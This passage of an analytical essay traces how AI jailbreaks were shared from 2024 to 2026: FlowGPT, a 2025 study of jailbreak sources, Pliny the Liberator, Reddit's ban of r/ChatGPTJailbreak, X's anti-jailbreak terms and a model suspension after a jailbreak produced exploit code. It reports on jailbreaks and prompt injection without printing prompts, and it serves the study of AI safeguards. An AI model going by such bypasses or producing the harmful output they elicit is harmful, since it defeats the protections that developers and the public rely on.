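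An app in this sense was a model with its creator's instructions already in place, which visitors could use by starting a conversation. *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined 376 such chatbots, collected in May 2024, that had the site's "NSFW" (not safe for work) tag and at least 1,000 conversations each. Almost three quarters were role-play characters, and another 17% generated stories. Only 15 or 21 (the paper gives both numbers) were general-purpose jailbroken bots of the "do anything now" kind.

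The researchers searched only for adult chatbots, so that sample can't show how common jailbreaks were on FlowGPT as a whole. Li and colleagues also found that the site didn't show the prompts behind the chatbots, so a visitor could use a jailbroken chatbot but couldn't copy its prompt and post it on Reddit. Earlier, when FlowGPT displayed prompts as text, visitors could copy and repost any upload.

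FlowGPT still exists, but it is no longer mainly a prompt library. Enterprise DNA's directory entry *FlowGPT* (2026) describes it as a place to chat with more than a million user-made characters and bots. Its owner, now called Kaon AI, lists it as one of four flagship products. In July 2026 the company announced that it had raised $60 million over several rounds, with Goodwater and DCM again among the investors. GamesBeat's *Kaon AI raises $60M for GenAI entertainment* covers the announcement without mentioning FlowGPT and names Emochi as the company's main product.

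### Discord and Reddit in 2025

JailbreakHub's published figures end in December 2023. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) covers jailbreaks and related attacks collected from January to May 2025. The researchers' software searched Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X (formerly Twitter) and security forums, first with a list of 127 terms and then with a language model that judged relevance. It found 352 candidates, of which 198 remained after the researchers discarded unreadable files and merged prompts with similar meanings.

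Of the 198 jailbreaks, 85 came from Discord (42.9%), 62 from Reddit (31.3%), 36 from GitHub (18.2%) and 15 from the forums (7.6%). Gasmi and colleagues tested all 198, in dozens of altered versions, on nine commercial models. Those from Discord succeeded most often, though only 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub. The differences between platforms were small by the researchers' own measure.

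The Reddit figure probably doesn't include r/ChatGPTJailbreak. The researchers list r/ChatGPT, r/PromptEngineering and r/LocalLLaMA as the subreddits they monitored. They introduce the list with "including" in one passage, which leaves room for others, but write "specifically" when they describe their data collection. If they left out the largest subreddit devoted to jailbreaks, their results can't show that Discord had overtaken Reddit. They also left out FlowGPT and every other prompt marketplace, so the figures don't help settle whether websites remained the main source after 2023.

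Gasmi and colleagues go further and describe Discord as the place where jailbreaks take shape before moving to slower platforms. Their data can't support that, because they took a single snapshot and didn't track how prompts spread. Their diagram of a jailbreak passing from forum to GitHub to Discord and on to Reddit is a made-up example. They also credit each of the 198 items to one platform, even if people had posted it on several. The claim may be right, since Shen and colleagues had seen some families start on Discord in 2023, but the 42.9% is a share of what the software collected and doesn't show where jailbreaks began.

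The two studies also show no clear shift between Discord and Reddit. Discord supplied 52% of the combined Discord and Reddit total in JailbreakHub and 58% in the 2025 sample. That difference could easily come from chance or from the choice of servers and subreddits.

Gasmi and colleagues monitored X but credited none of the 198 items to it. Yet Pliny the Liberator, the best-known jailbreaker of the time, was announcing new jailbreaks there.

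## Pliny the Liberator, the Reddit ban and new limits on sharing, 2024 to 2026

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of a jailbreaker who posts on X. Soon after an AI company releases a new model, Pliny usually announces a jailbreak of it, with screenshots of answers the model should have refused to give. The account was prominent by 2024, when VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* described a prompt that got OpenAI's GPT-4o to write explicit lyrics and attempt a diagnosis from an X-ray. Pliny had been jailbreaking models since 2023, including Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Phi.

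In May 2023 Pliny had also started a Discord server, BASI PROMPT1NG, and invited other jailbreakers to pool their methods there. Pliny was still promoting it in December 2025, in an interview with the podcast Latent Space. According to the notes for that episode, *Jailbreaking AGI*, listeners could find the server by searching for it or by asking Pliny or a second guest, John V, about it on X.

Nobody has documented a similar tie between Pliny and r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Pliny isn't on record as a founder, moderator or regular poster there. Members may well have pasted Pliny's prompts into the forum, but the published datasets can't confirm this because they don't list X as the source of any prompt.

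### What Pliny says jailbreaking is for

Pliny presents jailbreaking as a kind of liberation for both the models and their users. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, heard Pliny on another podcast that December. In a short comment, *elder-plinius*, Downes (2025) wrote that the podcast raised the question of whether guardrails censor users as well as the AI. Some of DAN's makers had made the same complaint.

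Pliny's other argument is that if one person can get around a new model's safeguards soon after its release, a serious criminal can too, and ordinary users put up with the refusals for nothing. Latent Space gave that part of the interview the heading "Security Theater vs Real Safety", where security theater means measures that look protective but stop very few attackers.

The usual answer is that safeguards can be useful without being unbreakable. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, a post from the summer of 2026, Anthropic accepted that it was probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It aimed to make jailbreaks hard to produce, to have other defences behind the first one, and to find serious jailbreaks before malicious people did.

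The two sides disagree mainly about whom the safeguards are meant to stop. Pliny's successes are good evidence that a skilled person can get through, but much weaker evidence that others can, unless Pliny publishes the prompt. Anyone can then copy in seconds a jailbreak that took an expert days to write. Albert answered this objection to publishing by saying that the models of early 2023 could do little harm, which is harder to argue about the models of 2026.

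Screenshots show that a prompt worked at least once, but not how often it failed or whether the answer was correct.

### One account compared with a forum

Someone with a large following can announce a jailbreak quickly. Followers know who wrote the jailbreak and don't have to sort through hundreds of attempts by strangers. Albert had already learned this from his tweet about GPT-4.

r/ChatGPTJailbreak was slower and messier, but it didn't depend on anyone in particular. Its posters rarely shared more than one jailbreak each, so the forum could lose almost any of them without much effect. Readers could also report in the comments that a prompt had stopped working, and someone else could post a repaired version. People can reply to a post on X too, but the author decides what to announce next.

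That makes it much easier for a single author to hold something back. Pliny could find a jailbreak and tell only the company concerned. A forum could not do this, because its moderators could remove a post only after someone had put it up, and others might have copied it by then. But the forum had a single address, so Reddit's staff could close it in one step.

### The ban of 18 December 2025

Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak on 18 December 2025. The forum had grown about seventeenfold since the spring of 2023, to more than 229,000 members. Visitors then saw a notice that the community had broken Rule 8. PiunikaWeb reported the ban within hours and cited a user on X, Max Quillren, who wrote that the community had received no warning. Apart from the notice, neither Reddit nor the moderators appear to have commented publicly on the reasons.

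A 2024 copy of Reddit's *Content Policy* states the rule: "Don't break the site or do anything that interferes with normal use of Reddit." The policy has separate rules against illegal content and against spam and vote manipulation. It also lists penalties milder than a ban, including asking users to stop and "quarantining" a community, which restricts it without closing it. Nobody has reported that Reddit tried any of these first.

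The rule doesn't obviously cover posting prompts for another company's chatbot. In a later clarification, Reddit said the spirit of the rule hadn't changed. It highlighted unregistered bots, unauthorized scraping (the automated copying of posts), apps that keep posts after their authors have deleted them, and software that creates accounts in bulk, but not jailbreaks. Members of the forum might have done some of the things listed, but no report accuses them of it.

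Reddit's figures suggest that the ban was unusual. In the second half of 2025, 76.7% of community bans were for spam, and 98.4% of the rest were for having no active moderators. Only about 0.4% of all community bans were for other reasons. These presumably include interfering with the site, unless Reddit's statistics use different categories from its ban notices.

The ban came with little explanation, and PiunikaWeb mentions speculation that the forum's prompts might have interfered with Reddit's deals to share data with companies such as OpenAI. They could plausibly have done so, because a language model that reads a Reddit thread can mistake text in it for instructions, a problem known as prompt injection, and a jailbreak forum contains many instructions for models to ignore their rules. But Reddit could presumably have left one forum out of the data it supplied, and there is no evidence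 that OpenAI or any other partner complained.

*r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, an opinion piece on the AI blog RoboRhythms, argues that Reddit meant the ban to send a message and discourage open discussion of jailbreaks. It cites the suddenness of the ban and Reddit's silence as evidence. The silence is poor evidence, since a company that wanted to send a message would probably have said what it was. The piece also describes the ban as ordinary enforcement of Reddit's content policy, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the ban was not routine.

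The ban may have had a more ordinary cause, such as a complaint about particular posts or a mistake by a Reddit employee. This is also a guess, and the notice fits all of these explanations about equally badly.

### Where the members went

PiunikaWeb reported that Discord servers were "filling up with displaced Reddit users" and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralized platforms, but it named no servers and gave no numbers. The article appeared on 18 December, the day of the ban, which was too early to tell whether the move would last. This report is the only evidence for the migration, though Discord would have been an obvious place to go.

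No successor of similar size is documented on Reddit. RoboRhythms says the activity moved elsewhere but doesn't say where. Some members may have stopped posting jailbreaks, and others probably used Discord or X already and lost only one of several places to read. Membership figures don't show how many people were in each group, and they include anyone who joined years earlier and never came back.

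In July 2026 David McCarthy, a former moderator of r/ChatGPTJailbreak, gave a free online class on writing jailbreaks built around a persona, and he planned a full course. In his announcement in *AI Jailbreaking for Everyone*, McCarthy (2026) describes himself as a red-teamer and a former instructor for the training company Learn Prompting. He argues that jailbreaking has an undeserved reputation as an underground activity and that professional red-teamers need to practise it. He doesn't say when he stopped moderating or whether any of the forum's members followed him.

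The forum's archive is a clearer loss. JailbreakHub covers the forum only up to November 2023, and researchers have no comparable public dataset for its last two years, when most of its members joined. Private copies may exist, but the ban made it much harder to check which jailbreaks appeared there first.

### The jailbreaking clause in X's terms

Two days before the Reddit ban, X had announced new terms of service that would take effect on 15 January 2026. Pliny noticed that they mentioned jailbreaking. Most press coverage had focused on another part of the terms, in which X asserted its rights to the Twitter name against a startup that wanted to revive it.

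The clause extends X's list of forbidden "misuse" to attempts to get around the platform's controls through "jailbreaking" or "prompt engineering, or injection", as quoted in CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. The comparable list in the 2024 terms had no such wording. Prompt engineering normally means writing prompts carefully, so the clause makes sense only if it forbids doing so to defeat a control.

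In its summary of the changes, X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) refers to "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services" but doesn't use the word "jailbreaking". It also says that users are responsible for their prompts and the outputs they obtain. A person who jailbroke Grok, X's built-in chatbot, would therefore be responsible for both the attempt and the answer. X could close that person's account under the terms.

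It is less clear whether the clause covers posts on X about jailbreaking another company's model. PiunikaWeb saw the change as part of what looked like a coordinated effort by the major platforms to shut down jailbreaking. CryptoSlate read it more narrowly, as a contractual basis for acting against people who defeat the safeguards on X's AI features. The narrow reading fits the quoted words better, because a post about Claude doesn't bypass any of X's controls. Pliny was still announcing jailbreaks on X in June and July 2026, which is consistent with the narrow reading but also with a broader ban that X wasn't enforcing.

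The evidence for coordination is weak. The announcements came close together, but X's terms applied to its services generally and must have taken some time to draft, while Reddit closed one forum under an old rule. PiunikaWeb also says that the code-sharing site GitHub was removing repositories, but gives no example. Pliny's own collection of jailbreaks was on GitHub when Downes linked to it on 11 December, a week before the Reddit ban.

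X has since replaced the terms again. The monitoring site ConductAtlas has a copy dated 9 October 2026. Its automated summary, *X Terms of Service*, doesn't mention jailbreaking, but that is weak evidence that the clause has gone, since the summary features only ten of the 83 provisions ConductAtlas counts.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was open only to a small group of organizations doing defensive security work. Because of a jailbreak, the US government placed export controls on both models on 12 June, barring foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

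The order came after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests or answers. As a safety margin, the company had set them to also block some requests that were probably harmless. By its account, the Amazon researchers had obtained only routine defensive work that fell within this margin, and had not reached the dangerous abilities the classifiers protected. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

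Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion because its product was off the market. But the comparison with other models is a sensible test, and outsiders with the report could repeat it. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

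Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone can find it. A jailbreak that is well known online scores high on the last point.

Posting a jailbreak publicly makes it more severe on that scale, even if the prompt doesn't change. DAN would have scored high for being easy to find and use, and low for added ability, at least if Albert was right about the models of early 2023. A prompt shared the same way in 2026 could score high on every criterion. The proposal doesn't count what defenders learn from a public jailbreak, which was the main benefit Albert claimed for sharing them.

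Anthropic also opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review. OpenAI's bug bounty had excluded jailbreaks in 2023, so people who found one then had less reason to report it privately.

### Pliny withholds a jailbreak

On 24 July 2026 Pliny announced a general jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of request, but withheld it for responsible disclosure, citing a fear that publishing it would lead to more bans on models.

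Albert had said in 2023 that better models would call for more discretion, but he was thinking of what people might do with the answers. Pliny was worried that governments might act against the models themselves. That worry is consistent with Pliny's older aim of giving everyone unrestricted access to AI, since a jailbreak that causes a model to disappear would work against that aim.

Private disclosure may not prevent that, however. The June controls followed a report by researchers at a large company, not a viral post. Telling the developer first gives it time to fix the flaw and prepare an answer for officials, but officials may still hear about the flaw and act before then.

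As of early December 2026, neither Pliny nor any AI company appears to have said whether anyone fixed the flaw or whether Pliny later released the prompt. It is also unclear whether the decision marked the start of a general policy, since Pliny had announced other jailbreaks on X that same summer.

Some sellers now offer access to jailbroken models by subscription. Their customers don't have to find a working prompt or replace it when it fails. The sellers have a commercial reason to keep their prompts secret. No evidence links these services to r/ChatGPTJailbreak or its former members.
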